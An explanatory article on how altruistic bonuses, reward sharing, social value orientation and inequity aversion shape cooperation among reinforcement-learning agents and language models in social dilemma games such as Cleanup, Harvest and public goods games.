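# Altruistic rewards, gifting and reward sharing among learning agents

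## Why does helping the group cost a learning agent?

Altruistic rewards, gifting and reward sharing change the scores that artificial agents learn from, so that an agent has a reason to do work that mostly benefits others. These methods belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use them because agents that learn only from their own scores tend to do badly in social dilemmas, which are games where each agent may gain by not contributing, yet all do better if all contribute. An agent that accepts a lower score to produce a shared benefit is called a contributor, and one that takes the benefit without contributing is called a free rider.

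### Rewards, returns and independent learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one play of the game, from start to reset).

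For several agents the usual model is the Markov game. At each time step the world is in some state. Every agent sees part of it and picks an action, the actions jointly fix the odds of the next state, and each agent then receives a reward of its own. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define what agent $i$ learns to maximise as a discounted sum of its own rewards. Written out term by term, it is

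$$V^i=\mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0+\gamma\, r^i_1+\gamma^2\, r^i_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything left to chance, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. All the agents' actions help determine $r^i_t$, but the sum includes only agent $i$'s own rewards. If agent $i$ eats the last apple in a patch that was feeding four others, the sum includes the apple it gained but not the others' losses.

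Most of the experiments use independent learners. Each agent updates its policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so it observes their learning only as a slow change in how the environment behaves. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how another one learns.

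Extrinsic reward is the score the environment gives an agent, such as +1 for an apple. A designer can add a second term, called intrinsic reward, and let the agent learn from the sum. Researchers judge the group's performance by extrinsic reward alone, because otherwise a designer could make any group look successful by adding intrinsic reward.

### Five players and a common pot

A small game with fixed numbers shows where the cost comes from. Five players hold 1 unit each, and each decides whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The game triples the pot and splits it equally among all five, whether they paid in or not. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a public goods game of this type with two different multipliers. With a single multiplier of 3, a player who contributes $c_i$ ends up with

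$$1-c_i+\frac{3}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}c_j$$

Each unit a player contributes becomes 3 units, split equally among the five players. The contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4. The four co-players gain 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total, so the group gains 2 overall. The contributor's loss of 0.4 is the cost of self-sacrifice, the extrinsic reward an agent loses by contributing instead of acting for itself.

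| Contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 9 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 3.0 | – | 15 | 1.00 |

A free rider who switches to contributing moves down one row and across to the contributors' column, and loses 0.4 from any starting row. A player who looks only at its own score therefore never contributes, whatever the others do, and five such players end with 1 unit each when they could have had 3.

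The loss also depends on group size, because a contributor gets back 3 divided by the number of players for each unit it contributes. With two players, it gets back 1.5 and gains by contributing. With three it breaks even, and with four or more it loses.

### Measuring how a group did

Two figures recur in nearly all the experiments. The collective return is the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode (Hughes and colleagues also divide by the number of steps, which makes it a rate). The equality score comes from the Gini index, the economists' measure of inequality. For $N$ agents with returns $R^1,\dots,R^N$ it is

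$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_{i}R^i}$$

A score of 1 means that everyone earned the same amount, however large or small. In the table, the score is 1 both when nobody contributes and when everybody does. The score becomes meaningless when the group's total earnings are near zero or negative, which can happen when agents are able to fine one another.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the equality score to this field, along with a sustainability measure, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A late average means the resource lasted. Hughes and colleagues kept both and added a count of the useful work each agent does. The count is needed because a group can have a high return and a fair-looking spread of rewards while one or two agents do all the work.

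### Cleanup and Harvest

A player in the pot game can contribute just by choosing to, but in the two games that Hughes and colleagues used, which are now the standard tests, it has to learn how to contribute. Both games put five agents on a grid, where each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of squares and an apple is worth 1.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate river, where waste collects. On each step new waste appears with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river and no apples grow. Below that level, apple growth increases linearly as the waste recedes. (The appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x "for a given saturation x". Read literally, this would mean apples grow faster when the river is dirtier, so x presumably stands for how far the river is from saturation.) Each episode begins with the river saturated, so nobody earns anything until somebody has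 cleaned. To hold the waste level steady after that, the group has to clear about one piece every two steps for the rest of the episode.

Cleaning earns no reward and carries no direct penalty, but it takes time that an agent could spend eating apples. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* that the cleaning beam reaches only a short distance. An agent must therefore leave the orchard to clean, and it can't eat apples while it is in the river. Unlike the fixed loss of 0.4 in the pot game, this loss depends on how many apples are available. A cleaner gives up nothing while the orchard is bare and gives up the most when successful cleaning has filled it.

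In Harvest, which has no river, an agent contributes by leaving apples unpicked. The probability that an empty spot regrows an apple depends on how many apples are within two squares of it: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and 0 with none. The average waits in the first three cases are 20, 50 and 200 steps, in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but the slower regrowth affects everyone who feeds in that area.

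Willis and colleagues saw the effect of that split when they trained agents in a later version of the game and added players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, and groups of five to seven stripped the map. Their explanation matches the pot game: as the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. But a larger group on the same map also has more agents eating the apples and is harder to coordinate, so the shrinking share is probably not the only cause.

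Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss carries no penalty. Fining can deter free riders, but each hit lowers the collective return by 51.

Later researchers have changed these rules, which affects comparisons of scores across papers. Willis and colleagues use seven agents. In one set of Cleanup experiments in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the cleaning beam fails half the time. The version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) deducts 1 point for each use of the cleaning beam, so an agent that cleans loses points as well as time. An agent still cannot harvest while it cleans, which is the trade-off that *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes.

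### Fear and greed

To call Cleanup a social dilemma one has to say what cooperating means in it, and no single action will do. An agent may step into the river by accident, or clean for ten steps and then eat for five hundred. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the word to whole policies. Hughes and colleagues extended their definition from two players to any number. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when $\ell$ of the $N$ agents cooperate. The game is a dilemma if:

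1. everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting, $R_c(N)>R_d(0)$;
2. everyone cooperating beats being exploited, that is, cooperating while the others defect;
3. at least one of two temptations to defect exists, which go by the names of fear and greed.

Fear and greed here are patterns of payoffs, not feelings. Fear means that an agent does better by defecting when the others defect, and greed means that it does better by defecting when the others cooperate. Leibo and colleagues illustrate these with three classic two-player games. Stag Hunt has fear but no greed. An agent facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, but an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. Chicken has greed but no fear. An agent facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, but an agent facing a defector gets 0 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. The Prisoner's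 Dilemma has both fear and greed, and so does the pot game, where a lone contributor gets 0.6 instead of 1 and a lone free rider gets 3.4 instead of 3.

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers draw a Schelling diagram instead. The economist Thomas Schelling devised it for yes-or-no choices that affect other people. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, starts with hockey players who all play bareheaded but would all accept a rule requiring helmets. The diagram's horizontal axis shows $\ell$, the number of other agents who cooperate. One curve shows what an agent earns if it also cooperates, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the other shows what it earns if it defects, $R_d(\ell)$. A dotted line often shows the group average. The vertical gap between the curves is what an agent gives up by cooperating at that point. A higher defectors'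 curve indicates fear at the left end, where no others cooperate, and greed at the right end, where they all do. For the pot game, the curves are parallel lines 0.4 apart.

Schelling also used $k$ for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else joins. In the pot game $k$ is 2, since two contributors get 1.2 each and would get 1 each if nobody contributed. Each would still do better by letting the other contribute alone. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) treats $k$ as a rough measure of difficulty, because a dilemma with a larger $k$ generally needs more coordination to resolve.

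Researchers estimate the curves for Cleanup and Harvest by simulation because nobody can derive them by hand. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators and defectors by restricting what some agents could do. They removed the cleaning action in Cleanup, and in Harvest they barred picking where apples were sparse. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast versions of such games, used agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, each told to care either about the group or about itself.

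On Cleanup, the two recent studies, SocialJax and OpenSocialJax, agree that the problem is greed, since a defector among enough cleaners eats while they work. OpenSocialJax finds no fear, because a lone cleaner among defectors gets some apples to grow, while a group without a cleaner gets almost none. In SocialJax, apples appear only once there are three cooperators. The studies differ on Harvest. SocialJax finds fear, but an agent there does better to hold back if everyone else does. In OpenSocialJax, an agent does better to defect however many others cooperate. The two versions have different rules, and the curves come from different policies. A Schelling diagram therefore depends on the game's rules and on what counts as cooperating, not just on the map.

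If fear is the only obstacle to cooperation, assuring an agent that the others will cooperate may be enough. Assurance does nothing against greed, because a free rider gains most when the others cooperate.

### What agents do when left to their own rewards

In the early Harvest experiment of Perolat and colleagues, selfish learners began by acting at random, and apples stayed plentiful for about 900 episodes. Then the agents became skilled at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. At the low point they gathered less than half of what they had gathered when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 the total recovered and slightly passed its old level, with little help from restraint. The agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer of them picking at any moment. They did this with a beam that removed its target from play for 25 steps and carried no penalty for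 any agent.

Selfish learners do even worse in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues found in 2020 that their selfish populations settled at a collective return of about −10, against 588 in a variant of Harvest. The agents fined each other heavily at first and learned to stop, but they never learned to keep the river clean. Selfish learners also fail in the 2025 SocialJax results, where Guo and colleagues report a mean return of 0 for agents that learn from their own rewards, and 970 for the same algorithm when every agent learns from the group's total.

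Selfishness may not explain all of that failure. An agent that starts beside a river saturated with pollution may have to clean for many steps in a row before the first apple appears, and random exploration seldom gets that far. Willis and colleagues capped the pollution while tuning their learning algorithm for this reason. But the agents that scored 970 faced the same river, so this difficulty alone cannot explain the score of zero.

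Large language models also tend to leave cleaning to others, even though they know what it is for. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues had eight models play versions of both games with hidden rules, in teams of five. The models did no training in the game but carried notes from one trial to the next. With seven of the eight models, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over five trials. With four of the models, total cleaning and returns also dropped, which points to free riding rather than a sensible division of labour. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

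The clearest measure of what an agent loses by helping comes from mixed teams, where five different models each controlled one agent. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the others all but stopped. It earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. The team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In Harvest, the same model stopped sparing apples after noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the orchard died as early as it did for the rest. The sizes of these effects are rough because each game was sampled on only three maps, but the contrast makes sense. Cleaning still helps the group when others free ride, because they cannot undo it, but they can eat any apple that another agent spares.

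Designers can change the contributor's incentives in three broad ways. They can add an altruistic bonus, an intrinsic reward that rises when other agents do better, so that in the pot game the 2.4 units going to the co-players also raise the contributor's own reward. They can make agents share, so that each keeps a fixed part of its extrinsic reward and passes the rest to the others, with the total unchanged. Or they can allow gifting, which gives each agent an extra action for handing reward to another during play. The agents must then learn whom to reward and for what.

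## How is a bonus for others' gains written into an agent's reward?

The simplest altruistic bonus is a weighted sum. At each step, agent $i$ learns from its own extrinsic reward plus a weight $w$ times the rewards of all the other agents:

$$\tilde r^i_t=r^i_t+w\sum_{j\neq i}r^j_t$$

A weight of $w=0$ leaves the agent selfish. At $w=1$, it learns from the group's total reward, or team reward. A negative weight would reward it for others' losses.

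In the pot game, a player who contributes loses 0.4 and raises its four co-players' earnings by 2.4 in total. Its altered reward therefore changes by

$$-0.4+2.4w$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds 1/6, however many others contribute.

Suppose $w$ is 0.2 and the four co-players all keep their units. A player who also keeps its unit scores 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, and one who contributes scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.88. The player learns to contribute, yet it still ends the game with 0.6 units while each free rider has 1.6. The bonus exists only in the training signal, so it outweighs the cost of self-sacrifice without refunding any of it. (Reward exchange has a similar formula, but it takes from one agent whatever it gives to another, so the total stays the same.)

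### Comparing weights

Researchers write the bonus in several ways, and the same behaviour then goes with different numbers. These are the weights at which a player in the pot game breaks even by contributing:

| What the player learns from | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| own reward + $w$ × sum of the others' rewards | $w$ = 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| own reward + $\alpha$ × the group's total, own reward included | $\alpha$ = 0.20 |
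| $(1-\alpha)$ × own reward + $\alpha$ × sum of the others' rewards | $\alpha$ = 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| own reward + $\lambda$ × average of the others' rewards | $\lambda$ = 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

The choice between summing and averaging the others' rewards matters most when the group grows. If the game multiplies the pot by $m$ and splits it among $n$ players, an agent breaks even on contributing when its weight on the sum is $\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$. With a multiplier of 3, this weight rises from 0.17 for five players to 0.26 for ten, and it never passes 1/3. The break-even weight on the average is $\frac{n-m}{m}$, which reaches 1 at six players. An agent that gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own would therefore contribute in a group of five but free ride in a group of seven.

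The version with the group's total comes from game theory. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own choice. For public goods games like this one, the paper derives a selfishness level of $(1-\frac{m}{n})/(m-1)$, which gives the 0.2 in the table.

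They also show that some games, including their version of the tragedy of the commons, have an infinite selfishness level, meaning that no weight makes the best outcome stable. The threshold depends on how much a player gains by deviating relative to how much the group loses. When players choose a continuous amount, one who takes slightly more than the ideal share gains in proportion to the excess, while the group's total barely falls because it is at its peak. A large weight can still bring such players close to the best outcome.

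### A single prosocial agent in a stag hunt

A bonus for others' gains can also benefit the agent whose reward includes it, if the only obstacle to cooperation is fear that the other agent won't cooperate. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied games where two agents each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In their basic version, each agent gets 2 if both hunt, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff $g$, which they varied. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both Nash equilibria, and the learners may settle on either.

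Whether the agents both hunt or both forage depends on what each expects the other to do. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$ will hunt when $2p+(1-p)g>1$. With $g=-2$, this requires $p$ above 3/4. Two agents that start out unsure will both forage, and seeing each other forage will make them expect hunting even less. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting its basin of attraction.

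Their prosocial agent learns from

$$U^i=(1-\alpha)\,r^i+\alpha\, r^j$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, the agent weighs both rewards equally. Foraging while the partner hunts now looks worse, because the partner's loss counts too. With $g=-2$, the probability of the partner hunting that makes hunting worthwhile falls from 3/4 to 3/8. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's $\alpha$, and that if just one player's $\alpha$ exceeds some level, the pair converges only to joint hunting. With these payoffs, that level is 1, where the agent ignores its own reward. They avoided such high weights in their experiments, since an agent with $\alpha$ of at most 0.5 gives up its own reward only when the total rises.

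In the two-player matrix game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Peysakhovich and Lerer also placed five agents on a network, where each played the same action against all its neighbours. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to one another, though, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

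The bonus did not produce good coordination in a "weak-link" game, even when all five players were prosocial and the multiplier was high. In this game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, which lowers its own reward, and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. The bonus probably failed because a player who raises its effort while another player's stays lower reduces its own reward without increasing anyone else's, so the bonus does not reward the extra effort.

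The same paper covers four games that unfold over time, including a version of Atari Pong learned from raw pixels. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but the benefit of making only one agent prosocial depended on how easily the pair cooperated by chance while exploring. In one grid game, a plant was worth 1 to an agent that picked it young, and 2 to both agents if it had matured. Agents playing at random often picked mature plants, so once one agent waited, the other could learn to wait too. In another game, a stag chased whichever agent was nearer. That agent usually collided with it alone, and even a prosocial agent learned to stay away.

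### Social value orientation

The weighted sum has no preferred way of dividing the total. An alternative is to give the agent a target for how reward should be split between itself and the others. McKee and colleagues took this idea in 2020 from social value orientation, a measure in social psychology of how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. They first turn the current split into a reward angle,

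$$\theta^i=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar r^{-i}}{r^i}\right)$$

where $\bar r^{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. An angle of 0° means the agent is getting everything, 45° means it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° means they earn while it gets nothing. The agent then learns from

$$U^i=r^i-\beta\left|\theta^{\text{target}}-\theta^i\right|$$

so it pays a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for any distance between the actual angle and its target. Since agents seldom eat apples at the same moment, McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time before comparing them. A weighted sum needs no such step, because it adds up to the same total whichever agent eats first.

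The angle does not depend on how much there is to divide. In the pot game it is 45° both when nobody contributes and when everybody does, so a target of 45° penalises neither outcome. A target of 90° favours contributing, because a lone contributor moves from 45° to 69°. But an agent can also get closer to 90° by throwing away its own reward, which helps no one.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. Some populations were uniform, with every agent sharing the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. Others were mixed, with targets scattered around an average between 15° and 75°. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

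| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | – |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | – |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | – |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

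(The dashes mark totals too close to zero for the equality score to mean anything.)

Uniform altruists produced a lot, but a few agents collected most of it. Every agent had the same target of earning nothing while others earned, which a whole group cannot meet at once. Most agents settled into doing the work, and a minority learned to eat the apples. The mixed population with an average of 75° avoided this split, and its return in Cleanup was more than three times that of the uniform altruists.

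McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of targets. Their design only partly supports that, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. They trained both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45°, where the mixed ones did slightly better, by less than the spread between runs. A target of 75° may simply work better than one of 90°. They also tuned $\beta$ only on uniform altruists, so the penalty may not have been the best one for the other targets. Within the mixed populations, a wider scatter of targets slightly raised the median agent's return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

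The targets shaped behaviour. In one mixed population per game, agents with higher targets did more cleaning and spared the last apple in a patch more often. They also tended to set off for the river while apples were still in view.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies social value orientation to language models in the Centipede Game, a turn-based social dilemma for two players. It conditions the models on an orientation without training them on an altered reward.

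### Evolving the reward

In all these designs, a person chooses the weight or the target. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let an evolutionary search choose the whole bonus. They replaced the fixed formula with a reward network, a neural network with two hidden units. It takes one number for each of the five players and outputs an intrinsic reward, which is added to the agent's extrinsic reward.

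Learning then runs at two speeds. Within a lifetime, each agent adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward network held fixed. Over many episodes, the search copies the networks that score well and makes small random changes to them. Wang and colleagues varied three parts of this procedure:

- **Ownership.** Each agent had a reward network of its own, which the search judged by that agent's extrinsic return, or all five players in an episode shared one, which the search judged by their collective return.
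- **Matching.** The five players came together at random, or by assortative matching, which grouped agents that had recently behaved about equally cooperatively.
- **Inputs.** The network received either a running average of each player's past rewards or each player's own forecast of its future rewards.

With past rewards as inputs, the combinations they tried came out as follows:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
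|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | Assortative | no better | no better |
| Individual | Random | no better | moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | very high | very high |
| Shared | Random | very high | very high |

Individual networks with random matching fail because evolution is subject to the same dilemma as the learners. A network that leads its owner to clean the river lowers that owner's return relative to the free riders around it, so the search discards it. Assortative matching removes this disadvantage by grouping cleaners together, but it needs an accurate record of who cooperated. A shared network removes it because all five players have the same bonus and the search keeps a network only if the group did well. The shared networks performed as well as the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, an intrinsic penalty for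 unequal earnings.

Forecasts worked worse than past rewards and made training less stable. Wang and colleagues say this is because forecasts are of little use until the agents have learned to make good ones.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units ended up almost unused, and Wang and colleagues interpreted the result as a plain bonus for others' rewards, much like the weighted sum. In Harvest, both units had large output weights of opposite sign. The researchers suggest that agents in this game needed a more complex reward to keep others from over-picking. The search found the form of the bonus, but in the shared design the researchers chose to value the group by scoring the networks on collective return.

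### Inferring altruism from behaviour

The weights of an agent that somebody else built, or of a person, have to be estimated from what it does. This is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent acts on

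$$R^i=r^i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r^j$$

and try to recover both its altruism level $\lambda_i$ and its own reward $r^i$. (They call $r^i$ the intrinsic reward, meaning what the agent wants for itself and not a term added by a designer.)

One action can have several explanations. An agent that cleans a river may value the apples that others will eat, or it may get something out of cleaning itself. Watching it in a single group may not be enough to tell which. With new partners who want different things, an altruistic agent should change its behaviour in a way that depends on their rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, in games with $n$ players, observing $n+1$ agents is enough to identify every $\lambda_i$ exactly and every $r^i$ up to a constant, provided that each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough and all play a slightly noisy equilibrium.

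Their preferred method first estimates the policies in each group, then favours rewards under which those policies would be close to optimal. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, on a scale where an error of 1 equals random guessing. The error in estimated altruism was 0.024 with observations from four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Their second method had an error of 0.059 with data from a single group. However, it assumes the exact kind of noisy equilibrium used to generate the data, which real behaviour may not follow, and it did worse in four-player games.

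Villin and Dimitrakakis showed why the separation matters in a simulated kitchen game. Three mildly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The researchers inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one of them with an AI partner whose altruism they could set to any level. When they inferred the rewards from all three pairings, raising the AI's altruism helped the remaining chef almost as much as it would have with the true rewards. When they used an existing method with data from only one pairing, raising the AI's altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm. If an agent's estimate of someone's reward is wrong, giving that estimate more weight can harm the person more.

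All the demonstrators were simulated, and the model assumes that they knew one another's rewards and were equally altruistic towards everyone. It has not been tested on human behaviour, where either assumption could be wrong.

### Language models trained on summed payoffs

Language models start these games with tendencies learned from human text, but reinforcement learning on their own scores can weaken those tendencies. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on three two-player dilemmas. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model at first earned more than two defectors would, then gradually shifted towards defection during training.

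*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) changes the reward used to train Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, so a reward that adds $w$ times the opponent's payoff to the player's own favours cooperation when $w$ exceeds 1/3. The paper's "utilitarian" reward is the sum of the two payoffs, so $w = 1$. Its "deontological" reward ignores payoffs and deducts 3 whenever the model defects against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move.

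Each training run had 1,000 rounds of updates, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. The prompt never named the game, labelled the moves "action1" and "action2", and asked for the highest possible score. Against a fixed opponent that copied the model's last move, the model trained on its own payoffs learned to defect, while the utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. Under the deontological reward, the model almost never defected against a cooperator. When the researchers trained a model on its own payoffs for the first 500 rounds and on either moral reward for the rest, it unlearned much of its selfish play.

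In tests on other games, the utilitarian model cooperated nearly always, whatever its opponent had done and whatever the payoffs were. Cooperating maximises the total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the model did badly in a game where the best joint result required the move labelled as defection. The tests show that it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total payoff. *MoralReason* (2025) raises a related objection, that the training and test games are too alike to demonstrate general moral behaviour.

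Piche and colleagues also trained on summed payoffs, using a larger model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct) and a game in which two players exchange messages each round and then propose how to split a set of coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. The roles vary, so both do best over time if the coins always go to the player who values them more. Models trained on their own payoffs claimed everything in every round and averaged 27.5 each. Models trained on the sum averaged 49.9, almost the maximum.

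Designers can also train an agent on example choices instead of a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the choices implied by a selfish or a moral utility function, then trains GPT-4o to imitate them. *CoopEval* (2026) doubts that prompting or fine-tuning models to be prosocial will keep working against real incentives as capabilities grow, citing findings that training models to reason makes them free ride more. The experiments of Tennant and colleagues cannot show whether this doubt is justified, because they used one small model that answered without reasoning.

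### Access to rewards and control of the group

Using the weighted sum assumes that the training process has access to every agent's reward and that one designer sets the weights for the whole group. Both assumptions hold in a laboratory simulation but are much less likely to hold when the agents belong to different companies.

Access to others' rewards is the easier requirement to relax. Policies need those rewards only during training, as Piche and colleagues note of their own method, and can then act on their own observations. Tennant and colleagues note that their deontological rule needs only a memory of the opponent's last move. Villin and Dimitrakakis replace the missing rewards with estimates.

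*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trains an agent, without external rewards, to increase the number of future states that another agent can reach. The reasoning is that having more options helps with almost any goal. But the number of options is only a proxy for the other agent's actual goal, and an agent that needs to reach one particular state may gain little from being able to reach more of the others.

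How much control a designer needs depends on the game. In a stag hunt, one prosocial agent can be enough, because once it hunts reliably its partner does best to hunt too. In the pot game, a single altruist changes nobody else's incentives. Each co-player still loses 0.4 by contributing, so the altruist's payoff stays at 0.6 for as long as the others learn selfishly. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned of this problem in 2017, and Piche and colleagues found it in language models. When they paired a model trained on summed payoffs with a selfish one, it averaged 17.5 and its partner 50.6. Two selfish models averaged 27.5 each, so it would have earned more by being selfish.

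Their remedy still adds the partner's gains to the agent's own but lets the weight on them vary. Advantage Alignment, the training method they adapted, multiplies the partner's gains by a running total of how well the agent has done compared with its expectations. The weight is positive while the partnership goes well and turns negative after the partner has exploited the agent. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other, less than the 49.9 of the unconditional altruists. Against selfish models they still got 26.2, while their partners got 30.0.

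## Does a penalty for unequal rewards work better?

An altruistic bonus rises with the other agents' total reward, however they divide it, which is how a population of uniform altruists could produce many apples while a few agents ate most of them. Inequity aversion instead penalizes differences between agents' rewards. One penalty, called guilt, applies when an agent earns more than others, and another, called envy, applies when it earns less.

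### Guilt and envy in the pot game

The formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people free ride in some experiments and cooperate in others. In the public goods experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. When players in a similar game could pay to punish one another, about 80% contributed everything they had. A single utility function can account for both results if some people dislike unequal outcomes. For player $i$ with payoff $x_i$ among $n$ players, it is

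$$U_i=x_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight on envy and $\beta_i$ the weight on guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy weighs at least as much as guilt, and that $\beta_i$ is below 1. At a guilt weight of 1, a player who is ahead of everyone would lose nothing by throwing away one of its units.

In the pot game, a free rider always ends 1 unit ahead of each contributor, because both get the same share of the pot and only the free rider keeps its unit. If the other four players contribute, free riding yields 3.4 minus a guilt penalty of $\beta$, while contributing yields 3.0 with no penalty. Contributing is therefore better if $\beta$ is above 0.4.

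If nobody else contributes, a player who keeps its unit has 1.0, the same as everyone else, and incurs no penalty. If it contributed, it would get 0.6 and fall 1 unit behind each of its four co-players, for a utility of $0.6-\alpha$. The guilt weight affects neither utility, so universal free riding remains a Nash equilibrium however large that weight is.

In between, when $m$ of the four co-players contribute, contributing pays if

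$$\beta m-\alpha(4-m)>1.6$$

| Co-players who contribute | Guilt weight needed, with no envy |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 0.40 |
| 3 | above 0.53 |
| 2 | above 0.80 |
| 1 | above 1.60 |
| 0 | no weight is enough |

An altruistic bonus with a weight above 1/6 on the others' rewards makes contributing the better choice for an agent, whatever the others do. Guilt can sustain cooperation but cannot start it when no one is contributing.

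A few selfish players can also undo everyone else's cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt derive a condition under which the only equilibrium is for everyone to free ride, and in the pot game two players with guilt weights below 0.4 are enough to meet it. If the other three contributed, they would earn less than those two, and envy would make that outcome even worse for them.

Envy becomes useful once players can fine one another, because a contributor can then close the gap without withdrawing its contribution. Suppose that taking 1 unit from another player costs the enforcer $c$ units. One enforcer can sustain full contributions from four selfish co-players if its guilt weight is at least 0.4 and

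$$c<\frac{\alpha}{4(1+\alpha)}$$

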